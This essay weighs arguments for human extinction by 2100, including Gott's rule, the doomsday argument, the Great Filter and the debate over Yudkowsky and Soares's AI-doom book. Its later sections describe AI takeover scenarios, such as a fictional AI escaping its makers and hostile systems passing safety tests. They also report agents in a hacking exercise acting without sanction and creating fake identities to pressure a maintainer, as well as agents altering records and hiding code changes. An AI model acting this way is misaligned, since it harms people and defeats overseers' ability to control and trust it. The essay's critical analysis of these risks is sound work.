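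In 1847 a colleague of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis died of an illness similar to childbed fever after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that students were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers, and made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The death rate among mothers in the students' clinic fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Biologists didn't identify the bacteria responsible until decades later, and many doctors rejected his conclusion in the meantime.

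The meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, fossils of the same small freshwater reptile are found on both sides of the Atlantic, and belts of rock and traces of ancient glaciers continue from one continent to the next. Physicists soon showed that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Most geologists rejected drift until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s.

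Philosophers disagree about what such cases prove. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences typically takes evidence that the effect varies with the cause and evidence that a mechanism connects them. On this view, known as the Russo-Williamson thesis, Semmelweis's critics were asking for something he lacked. Jeremy Howick and other opponents reply that good comparisons can be enough on their own. Aspirin relieved pain for some 70 years before anyone worked out how. Phyllis Illari later defended a milder reading of the thesis, which requires evidence that some mechanism exists but not knowledge of its details. A careful comparison can supply some of that evidence, which makes the milder reading easier to accept but leaves the two sides less to disagree about.

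Semmelweis and Wegener lacked a full mechanism, but both had other evidence. Semmelweis had two similar groups with different death rates, and an intervention that removed the difference. Wegener had many independent facts that would be strange coincidences if the continents had never moved. If five independent facts are each five times as probable with drift as without it, together they multiply the odds of drift by 3,125, which raises a credence of 0.1% to 76%.

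An extinction claim could have support even without a known mechanism. Suppose trials of ocean seeding had killed everybody around the seeded bays and nobody around the others, and the deaths had spread further inland with each extra tonne of iron. We wouldn't need to know the chemistry to be very worried, but the columnist has no such trials.

Semmelweis and Wegener also made mistakes when they went beyond their evidence. Semmelweis came to insist, wrongly, that every case of childbed fever came from decaying animal matter. Wegener thought the Americas were moving away from Europe and Africa at about 2.5 metres a year, roughly 100 times too fast. A prediction of human extinction by 2100 depends on the same two kinds of claim, that the effect will reach everyone and that it will happen quickly.

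Some well-known arguments for extinction use neither a mechanism nor a comparison. They start from a single general fact, such as how long humans have existed or the lack of visible signs of alien civilizations. Because these facts have nothing to do with iron, even a sound argument of this kind would raise the probability of extinction with or without ocean seeding. It would therefore give little support to the claim that the iron is the cause, though it could support the more general claim that humanity is near extinction.

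### Certain in the end

Any constant risk, however small, makes extinction certain eventually, because the chance of having survived keeps shrinking towards zero. But this can take a very long time. If the risk is 0.1% in this century and every later one, extinction becomes more likely than not after about 69,000 years (693 centuries, or ln 2 divided by 0.001), and its probability reaches 95% after about 300,000 years.

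Extinction is not certain, even in the long run, if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk starts at 0.1% per century and halves every century, the chance that humanity ever goes extinct is about 0.2%. If it falls more slowly, to half the original risk in the second century, a third in the third and so on, extinction is eventually certain, but the chance that it has happened doesn't reach 50% for about 10³⁰⁰ centuries.

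The argument can't support a higher probability of extinction this century than the rate it assumes. For hazards that people have always faced, humanity's survival so far limits that rate to roughly 0.1% a century. Someone who claims a 95% chance of extinction within a century must justify a far higher rate on other grounds.

### Gott's rule

Gott's rule starts from how long something has already lasted. Suppose humanity has existed for t years, and that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in its whole span. Humanity ends within the next y years only if more than t/(t + y) of its span has already passed. The probability of that is 1 − t/(t + y), or

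P(ending within y) = y/(t + y)

Gott used this reasoning on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. In PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*, he applies the same reasoning to our species, which he takes to be 200,000 years old, and gets a 95% chance that it has between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years left. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), his paper on the method, gives the corresponding total lifespan as 0.2 to 8 million years. That range includes the roughly one million years that other human species seem to have lasted.

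The rule also has a decent record. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. The 95% range was right for 94.55% of them, with one case undecided. But a good average result was to be expected, because an arbitrary date will fall somewhere in the middle of most leaders' time in office. The rule can still give absurd results in a particular case, such as an even chance that a 90-year-old woman will reach 180.

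The rule fails for a person's lifespan because we know roughly how long people live. The physicist Caves (2008) argues that the usual derivations of the rule are flawed, and that people should use it only for things with no identifiable time scale. Humanity has several, including the lifespans of similar species and the age of its most dangerous technologies, so on his view the rule shouldn't be used for human extinction.

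Someone who uses the argument anyway must decide whether to count years or births. With 300,000 past years, the chance of extinction in the next 100 is 100/300,100, or about 0.03%. Counting births treats the present as a random point among all human births. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts births so far at about 117 billion and, according to the National Institute of Corrections, projects another 4 billion between 2021 and 2050. That is about 138 million a year, or nearly 14 billion a century. Births are already falling, so 13 billion is a reasonable guess for the next 100 years, which makes the chance of extinction 13/(117 + 13), or 10%.

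The 117 billion figure is less reliable. The Bureau calls the calculation "part science and part art". The Random Lives blog post *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it, and notes that estimates of world population in 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 20 million. Other writers on these arguments use figures from about 50 billion births to 100 billion, give or take a factor of three.

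| What is counted | So far | Next 100 years | Chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 300,000 | 100 | 0.03% |
| Births, high count | 300 billion | 13 billion | 4% |
| Births, Population Reference Bureau | 117 billion | 13 billion | 10% |
| Births, low count | 50 billion | 13 billion | 21% |

Uncertainty about the number of past births changes the answer about fivefold, but counting births instead of years changes it 300-fold, because population has grown so much. The next century is a tiny part of the human timespan but would contain a tenth of all human births up to its end. If humanity is to last much longer at anything like its present size, the present can't be a typical moment by both measures, and the rule gives forecasters no basis for choosing between them.

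Considering possible causes of extinction could help a forecaster choose between counting years and counting births. The rate of asteroid impacts doesn't depend on population, so years are the natural unit for that risk. Risks from inventions might grow with the number of people inventing things, which is some reason to count births. But a forecaster who chooses this way has started to reason about mechanisms.

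Gott's rule therefore supports at most about a 10% chance of extinction in the next century, or 20% with the lowest count of past births. Any estimate above 0.03% depends on treating oneself as a random draw from all the people who will ever live, which the doomsday argument tries to justify.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. The usual illustration, which Ćirković uses in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, involves two urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other, say, a million. You can't tell which is which, so you start at even odds. You draw a ball from one urn and it is number 7. The chance of that was 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one, so the Bayes factor is 100,000 in favor of the small urn, and you should be almost sure that you drew from it.

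The argument applies the same reasoning to people, numbered in order of birth, instead of balls. Neal (2006) sets out the steps in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* before arguing against them.

1. Choose prior probabilities for N, the number of people who will ever live. Neal's example gives even odds to 100 billion (humanity dies out fairly soon) and 100 trillion (it spreads through the galaxy).
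2. Treat yourself as a random draw from all N people. The chance of having any particular birth rank r is then 1/N, provided that N is at least r.
3. Multiply each prior by 1/N. If you are about the 60 billionth person, the shorter future gains by a factor of 1,000, and the odds of the long one fall from even to 1 in 1,000.

The second step, called the self-sampling assumption, increases whatever risk of extinction a person already believed in. The size of the increase depends on how many people would ever live if humanity survived this century. For the table, suppose that 117 billion people have been born so far and that extinction this century would bring the final total to 124 billion.

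| Prior chance of extinction this century | Total births if humanity survives it | How long that takes at 130 million births a year | Chance of extinction after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 billion | 640 years | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 6,800 years | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 trillion | 770,000 years | 7.5% |
| 1% | 100 trillion | 770,000 years | 89% |

In the last row, a forecaster who gives extinction this century a 1% chance, and otherwise expects humanity to last about as long as an ordinary species, ends up at 89% without learning of any new danger. Much of that increase comes from allowing only two possible futures. If 9 of the other 99 percentage points go to the one-trillion future, the result drops to 45%. If the prior favours no particular scale, the argument gives the same 10% as Gott's rule for births.

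Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, derives that formula differently. He allows for an unknown number of civilisations of unknown sizes, and puts the chance that humanity won't survive the 21st century at 13%. So if the self-sampling assumption is right, the argument can support about 10% on fairly neutral assumptions and 90% on lopsided ones.

### Random draw from what?

Neal objects mainly that the answer depends on who counts as a possible "you". The class could be *Homo sapiens*, the whole genus, or all the great apes. Oddly, if archaeologists found that an extra 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, the odds of colonising the galaxy would double from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. If our descendants put computers in their brains and no longer count as human, "doom" might mean only that everyone had an implant.

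Haussler (2018), in *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, suggests that the reference class may contain only people who wonder about humanity's fate. In that case, it could shrink because somebody answers the question.

Simpson thinks these worries are harmless. He compares birth order with latitude. A person born in Scotland can use the number of people born further south to guess how many were born further north. They can do this within Scotland, Britain, Europe or the world, and each guess is reasonable for its own class. A problem arises only when people choose a class after looking, such as "everyone born since the first nuclear weapon".

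Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give a similar answer with more mathematics. You can infer something from being human about how numerous *Homo sapiens* is and, separately, about how numerous the genus is, and the two conclusions don't conflict. They find that the choice of reference class makes no difference as long as the class is large enough for the question.

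 But the calculation only estimates how many members a chosen class will have, and a class can end without anybody dying.

Neal also points to people for whom the reasoning goes badly wrong, such as the 100 residents of a hypothetical village, the highest in the world, who think the world's population might be a few million or a few billion. By the same logic, their extreme position favours the smaller figure by a factor of a thousand. Simpson answers, as do Brewer and colleagues, that any statistical method misleads a few people with unusual data. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they aren't among the first 5% of humans, 95% of them will be right, however long humanity lasts.

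That is the argument's best point, but you already know your approximate birth rank. Both a short human history and a long one include exactly one 60 billionth person, so having that rank does not seem to favour either.

### Counting existence as evidence

The self-indication assumption formalizes this doubt. It treats your existence as evidence that many people exist, and so multiplies the prior for each N by N. The doomsday argument then divides the result by N, which cancels the first step, so a prior of 1% stays at 1%.

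Neal gives a good example of why a person's existence might count as evidence. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child, in one of two ports, or two children, one in each port. A child of his who knows this, but doesn't know which port he would have chosen for a single child, should put the chance of having a half-sibling at two-thirds. This is because the child's mother was certain to have a child with him if he had two, but had only an even chance if he had one.

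The assumption has an implausible consequence, though. If the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species under one theory and ten under an equally plausible one, anyone who accepts the assumption should favour the first theory by a trillion to one before considering any astronomical evidence. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem. Ćirković finds the arguments for the assumption flawed or inconclusive.

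Simpson claims that his version still holds under the assumption. His calculation takes the total number of observers as given and divides them among civilisations, so larger civilisations mean fewer civilisations. For someone who takes the number of inhabited planets as given instead, larger civilisations mean more observers, and the cancellation returns. Simpson gives no strong reason to prefer his starting point.

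Neal's own solution is full non-indexical conditioning. You condition on the fact that somebody with all your memories exists, and ignore the further fact that this person is you. The chance that a person with your memories and your rank r exists is the same for every N that is at least r, so the doomsday effect again disappears.

Brewer and colleagues object that Neal's method leads back to the presumptuous philosopher. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. If her prior is spread across orders of magnitude, Neal's method makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Their alternative, full indexical conditioning, adds the fact that Alice is the observer in question, which introduces a factor of one over the number of observers. She then learns only that the universe probably produces at least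 one observer.

The same 1/N factor that turned 1% into 89% in the table restores the doomsday argument. Brewer and colleagues call the factor's effect mild, but that holds only for people whose priors don't include a vast future or who have other strong evidence about the future.

A forecaster can at least treat the doomsday argument consistently with the anthropic shadow. Counting survival as evidence was the better answer to the shadow, and the same reasoning favours the self-indication assumption here. That is a good reason to give the doomsday argument little weight, but giving it no weight would be overconfident because experts were still defending its central step in 2026.

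### The Great Filter

The last argument is from *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), which argues that our descendants have some chance of spreading across the galaxy within a million years, and that other civilisations should have had the same chance. They would have visibly changed the stars they reached, yet no civilisation among the billion trillion stars we might have heard from seems to have done so. At least one step between dead matter and an expanding civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable.

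Hanson lists nine steps, which start with a suitable star system, continue through simple cells, sex and tool-using animals to "where we are now", and end with expansion. If the improbable step is in the past, humanity is "rare and lucky", in the words of *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026). If it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation like ours fails to expand.

We can't easily tell from the history of life how hard the past steps were. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to pick five locks, which would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. Earth's major steps could likewise be fairly evenly spaced and still differ enormously in difficulty.

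Hanson thought that most of the filter was probably in the biological steps. But he also gave an illustration with eleven steps, each with about a 1% chance of success, the last being that humanity avoids both destroying itself and permanently banning colonisation. The 1% comes only from dividing the total improbability equally among the steps, so it isn't evidence of a 99% chance of doom. If the origin of life were 100 times harder than he supposed, the last step could be easy.

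Even a real 99% chance of failure needs a date. The table assumes a constant risk until expansion begins.

| Time until expansion begins | Chance of failure per century |
|---|---|
| 300 years | 78% |
| 1,000 years | 37% |
| 10,000 years | 4.5% |
| 1 million years | 0.05% |

Hanson thought the necessary spacecraft might be possible within a few centuries, so the top row isn't unreasonable. But failure to expand needn't mean extinction. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that civilisations get stuck before they can build a self-expanding industry in space. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling birth rates as the filter, and expects them to threaten extinction only after 2500. Neither paper supports a forecast of extinction by 2100.

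### An empty sky may be unsurprising

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) question whether the lack of signs of alien civilisations needs a special explanation. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for several factors, such as the share of planets that develop life.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how single estimates for uncertain factors can make an empty galaxy seem almost impossible. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If each is set to its middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it is empty is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of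 the time, because a few low values are enough to make life very rare.

Nobody knows how often life begins, even to within dozens of orders of magnitude. Using rough distributions for every factor in the Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations.

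They then asked which estimates the silence should change. Their median estimate of the share of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on how they modelled the search. Their median estimate of a civilisation's lifespan fell by a factor of roughly two at most. Because most of the change falls on the least certain factor, they concluded that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humans will soon die out. This conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

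A late filter also has to stop almost every civilisation that reaches it. If a million civilisations reached our stage and 99% destroyed themselves, 10,000 would still be left to spread through space. The claim that one hazard could do this, whatever a civilisation's biology or politics, is hard to support without a mechanism.

Finding primitive life elsewhere, such as microbes on Mars, wouldn't automatically be bad news for humanity. The argument that it would be is that such a discovery would suggest the early steps are easy and the hard one lies ahead. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) tested this argument with different priors. The discovery lowered the expected chance of reaching the last stage when the difficulty of each step was independent of the others, but raised it when the steps were all easy or all hard together.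 Verendel and Häggström thought their perfectly linked prior too extreme, but it shows that the effect of the discovery depends on how the difficulties of the steps are related.

The self-indication assumption makes the filter more threatening again. It gives more weight to universes with many civilisations at our stage, and if there are many but we see none, most must fail later. Katja Grace made this argument in 2010. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) works out a version for civilisations that spread between galaxies. If q is the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand, each prior probability for q should be divided by q. Someone who starts with even odds between q = 50% and q = 0.5% becomes 99% sure of the lower figure.

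The assumption that defeats the doomsday argument introduces another pessimistic argument. Full indexical conditioning, by contrast, keeps the doomsday factor but gives no general reason to expect a crowded universe. A forecaster can't avoid both pessimistic arguments by using a different rule for each.

The Great Filter could support at most something like an 80% chance of extinction this century, and only if the filter lies almost wholly ahead, expansion would come within about 300 years, and failure nearly always means extinction. Olson and Ord offer a way to test part of the reasoning. The same calculation divides the prior for the fastest practical speed of expansion by the cube of that speed, so someone who starts with equal odds on a tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light should end up 99.9% sure of the slower one. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, the calculation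 will have failed, and its pessimistic conclusion about human survival will lose its support too.

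## Judging the claim that a more capable opponent would win by unknown means

Unlike iron dropped from a ship, an intelligent opponent could seek out herders in Mongolia and try something else when people find a way to cope. It might therefore reach the isolated groups that tend to survive famines and epidemics.

The most prominent claim that a more capable opponent would cause human extinction comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. The book's thesis is its title, where "it" is artificial superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence would kill everyone but not how, and they think nobody could know the method in advance.

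### The case in its own terms

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the argument for doom before criticising it. The argument goes that engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. It also holds that a system that has learned to succeed at hard tasks will behave as if it wants things, as the chess program Stockfish behaves as if it wants to win. The goals it seems to have needn't match what its makers intended. Evolution similarly favoured people who survived and reproduced, but they ended up with other desires too, such as a craving for ice cream.

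The next step is that most things a superintelligence might want would leave no room for people, even if it hated no one. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review that accepts about half of the book, gives examples of projects that would kill everyone as a side effect, such as using up the oxygen in the air or releasing enormous amounts of waste heat. Engineers would also have only one try. They could safely test weaker systems, but the first one strong enough to kill everyone would already have to be safe.

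Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to argue that people can be confident of losing without knowing how they will lose. Someone who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing but can't say which piece will deliver checkmate, because anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves would play as well as Stockfish. They also compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, which would lose to weapons its officers couldn't have described. Three chapters of the book tell the story of an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and takes over the world, but they offer it as an illustration and don't expect events to follow it. In an interview that Kraus mentions, Yudkowsky told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

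If the chess argument works, a forecaster can be nearly certain of extinction without knowing the mechanism.

### What makes the chess forecast sound

Chess players have ratings, which organisers calculate from their results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A good club chess player might be rated 2,000 and the world's best player about 2,840. That 840-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 99.2%. We can forecast this without knowing the moves because the forecast is a base rate, drawn from thousands of earlier games between players of known strength under the same rules. Similarly, a builder can use the record of late buildings to expect delays without knowing the cause.

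Humanity has no record of contests against a superintelligence, and no rating scale includes both sides. Even if a test could measure the gap in ability, nobody knows how to convert that gap into a probability that the superintelligence would take over the world.

The lack of fixed rules in the real world partly helps Yudkowsky and Soares. Neither side in chess can invent a new piece, but in the real world the more capable side would probably discover more of the useful technology that nobody has found yet. But the value of skill depends on the game and the starting position. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, and the best chess player in the world can't win with only a king. Chess ratings assume that both sides start with the same pieces, whereas humans would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies. How long humans kept that advantage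 would depend on how much control of these they handed over to AI.

The reviewer in The Argument prefers a comparison with parents and small children. A five-year-old who has spilled superglue doesn't realise how much a parent can tell from the glue on the floor and on their hands, and children's plans to trap their parents fail for similar reasons. This is a good argument against relying on a clever plan to contain something much smarter than its guards. But parents also have the keys, the money and longer arms, just as the modern army in the other comparison has its weapons before the battle starts. Both comparisons mix superior thinking with superior resources, and the dispute is largely about whether superior thinking would lead to superior resources.

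Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, accepts that conquering continents and building the atom bomb took ambition, teamwork, capital and labour as well as intelligence. He expects a superintelligence to acquire all of these, since it could copy itself, work faster than people and operate machines anywhere. This causal argument is more useful to a forecaster than the chess analogy because people can dispute its steps.

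### Five premises

The claim needs five things to be true, and they have different kinds of support.

| Premise | Main support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | Investment, companies' stated plans, recent progress | Trend and causal argument |
| It wants something incompatible with human survival | Training selects for behaviour, which many different motives could produce | Partial mechanism, plus the analogy with evolution |
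| It can prevail | Chess, the cavalry regiment, advantages in speed and copying | Mostly analogy |
| Everyone dies, instead of merely losing control | Side effects of using the planet's resources | Outline of a mechanism |
| Nobody corrects it in time | No safe test of a system that could win | Mechanism, plus analogies with space probes and nuclear reactors |

None of the five premises is based on how often such a thing has happened before. The first is separate from the book's thesis, which covers only what follows if somebody builds a superintelligence, but a forecaster needs it to estimate the overall probability of extinction. To be 95% sure of extinction once the system exists, a person must give the other four premises an average probability of about 98.7%, each assuming the earlier ones hold.

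The reviewer in The Argument identifies two more premises that are hardly defended. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about this premise, because many people imagine a much better ChatGPT and don't see why it would plot anything. Harms replies that a system clever enough to answer every question would also be a kind of agent, and that companies are making chatbots more independent anyway. The second point is hard to deny. The other premise, that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense, matters more for policy than for a forecast.

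### Evidence about what it would want

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no testable theory. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They point out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training didn't cover, and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone's good behaviour could be explained away like this. They give the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, who might be trying to poison everyone, though the idea is implausible without specific evidence of malice.

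The cookie example is weaker than it seems, because people trust the colleague after knowing a great many colleagues, almost none of whom were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with systems able to overpower humanity.

Missing evidence counts against a theory only if the theory predicted that evidence. In a line-by-line reply to the Mechanize essay, the forum user S.K. argues that current models couldn't take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would have little reason to try. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of seeing no takeover plots so far is 97% if Yudkowsky and Soares are right and 99.9% if they are wrong. Seeing none then gives a Bayes factor of only 1.03 against them.

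The same rule limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can claim as support. In an online supplement, they list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler, and say that these look just like what their theory predicts. If so, better behaviour would have been evidence against it. Suppose such blackmail has a 60% chance of occurring if their theory is true and a 30% chance if a rival theory is true. Seeing blackmail then doubles the odds in favour of their theory, and not seeing it would have cut them by 43%. If they count the bad behaviour in their favour and explain away the good, the charge of unfalsifiability is fair. But it would apply only to that use of the evidence, since the theory itself does somewhat change what people should expect to see.

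Barnett and colleagues also called harmful behaviour rare, but the 2026 incident reports make that claim harder to defend. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused to approve the code. Anthropic, which makes the model behind most of these actions, separately reported four incidents in its own tests, where a model had been wrongly told it had no internet access.

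The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it found no resulting harm. The agents were trying to finish the exercise, and nothing suggests that they were trying to kill anyone. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than the company's earlier models did. So a system can harm people while pursuing a goal unrelated to them, as the book predicts. But the reports don't show that a stronger system would try to kill everyone or could succeed.

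The underlying disagreement is about how closely training can shape what an AI wants. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution could shape human wants only through genes, whereas training adjusts every part of an AI system directly, so an AI's wants should match its training much more closely. Kraus adds that engineers, unlike evolution, can stop, run tests and make changes. Harms replies with an example from the book's supplement. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about red barns, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and its trainers would see the same red barn in each case.

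The barn example illustrates a real mechanism by which a system could acquire unintended goals, but it gives less support to the claim that almost any unintended goal would be fatal. A system that cared too much about approving looks would be a nuisance and perhaps a danger, but a forecaster needs a further argument to conclude that it would wipe out the people who give them.

### Can people correct it in time?

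Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer the way cars and planes did, with people building it, finding faults and improving the next version. They see no sharp line between systems that are too weak to resist control and systems that can defeat everyone. They say Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can spot and fix problems. They note that chatbots have become far more obedient since the first GPT model. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, though it has also found new kinds of misconduct, such as agents altering records and hiding changes to code.

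Yudkowsky and Soares answer by analogy that people who try to enslave hostile dragons will be roasted once the dragons are fully grown, however quickly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, which is true but doesn't fully answer the argument. Slow progress allows more tests, but each test is run on a system that can't win, so a patient system with hostile goals would pass them all.

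Slow progress could still help if some hostile systems acted too early or clumsily, because their failures would warn people. The agent that invented fake identities was clumsy enough for the software project's maintainer to stop it. So the disagreement is about whether early failures would be representative of later systems, and whether people would act on them.

Harms doubts that a warning would save humanity. An AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice it, unite against it, defeat it, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step had an 80% chance and the steps were independent, the chance of all five would be about one in three. But people would already have noticed an AI frightening enough to unite governments, so the steps are related and the true chance could be much higher.

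Kraus points out that the Sable story makes correction look harder than it needs to be. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when things go wrong. In reality, by 2026 a government institute was testing leading models for dangerous abilities and publishing what went wrong. People are therefore paying more attention than they do in the story, although Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that noticing a problem doesn't fix it.

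### Could it kill everyone?

Nello Cristianini, the professor of AI who asked in Freethink for specific explanations, wrote two years before the book came out. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 22-word statement, listed eight broad kinds of risk on its website. Cristianini thought only one of them, the use of AI in weapons, was clearly connected to extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares face criticism whether or not they describe how a superintelligence would win. Critics like Cristianini ask for a route when they give none, and when they tell the story of Sable, Kraus finds a place at each step where ordinary precautions, such as better security at the company or in laboratories, might have stopped the AI. They answer that a superintelligence would find another way. That may be true, but the forecaster is then relying on the claim that it can prevail and has learned nothing from the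 story about how likely this is.

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes their work. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change in turn, and asked whether AI could use each to kill every human. They didn't ask whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

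RAND's 2025 report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI could launch every warhead. Extinction through disease or deliberate changes to the climate seemed possible but immensely hard to bring about. The main obstacle to extinction by disease was that some communities would isolate themselves. The report also concluded that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

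The team also identified four things an AI would need. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The study supports "possible" but not "nearly certain", because it estimates no probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that it covers only three known threats, whereas a superintelligence might use something nobody has thought of. They would also reject the first requirement, since they expect people to die as a side effect. But an unknown method would still need equipment and energy, and the AI would still have to outlast the workers who keep its power stations running. A forecaster can check those requirements as AI develops, for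 example by looking at whether robots can run a power grid without human help.

Harms thinks critics underestimate what an AI could do in the open. If it needed to run experiments, it could have money, allies and access to laboratories, and if exotic technology proved impossible, it could use robots with guns. Kraus is less sure, because experiments take time and by the time they finish there may be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to side with each other, which would follow if nobody could control the goals of any of them. The argument about whether the AI could win therefore depends partly on the earlier argument about what goals AI systems would have.

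Even a complete victory for AI might not mean extinction, just as a chess player usually loses with several pieces still on the board. Many people who talk about AI "doom" don't mean extinction either. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean that literally everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

Defeat by an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI used the whole planet for its own purposes, or if it saw any surviving humans as a threat. Humans might survive if the AI cared even slightly about people, because keeping a few million alive would take a tiny share of the Earth's resources. Harms also suggests that an AI could win without a war, by offering people pleasures that made them stop having children. This would eventually cause extinction, but probably not by 2100. A forecaster should therefore ask for separate probabilities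 of defeat and of extinction by a given date.

### When some of the arguments fail

Harms was replying to a philosophy blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated the chance of disaster in five stages. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds such systems, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that people see a warning and stop, and 20% that the AI can't win anyway. The chance that none of these happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. That figure includes the permanent loss of human control as well as extinction.

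Harms sees this as another case of the multiple stage fallacy. Several of the blogger's reasons for optimism at the third stage are forms of ordinary training, which has already failed by then. If the chance that better methods work is 30% instead of 70%, and the chance of a successful warning is 30% instead of 60%, the total risk rises from 2.6% to 10.6%. (The 30% figures are invented.) Harms also shows that dividing a prediction into stages can produce a frightening answer. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year, its chance of extinction over a century is 63%.

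Harms's criticism is a good reason to distrust the 2.6% estimate, but it doesn't justify one of 95%. Correcting the double counting raises the estimate, but how much depends on the same disputed premises.

In *The statement "IABIED" is true*, Kendiukhov (2025) argues that the claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would hold even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because to survive, people must solve many hard, independent problems at once, with little time. If there are ten such problems and an 80% chance of solving each, the chance of solving them all is only 11%.

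Having several arguments could strengthen some of the premises. If four separate arguments suggest that an AI's goals will go wrong, one may be enough even if the other three fail. But extra arguments about its goals can't make up for a weak case that it would win, since the conclusion needs both. The problems may also be linked, because a reliable way to read an AI's goals would help people train it, test it and catch it early.

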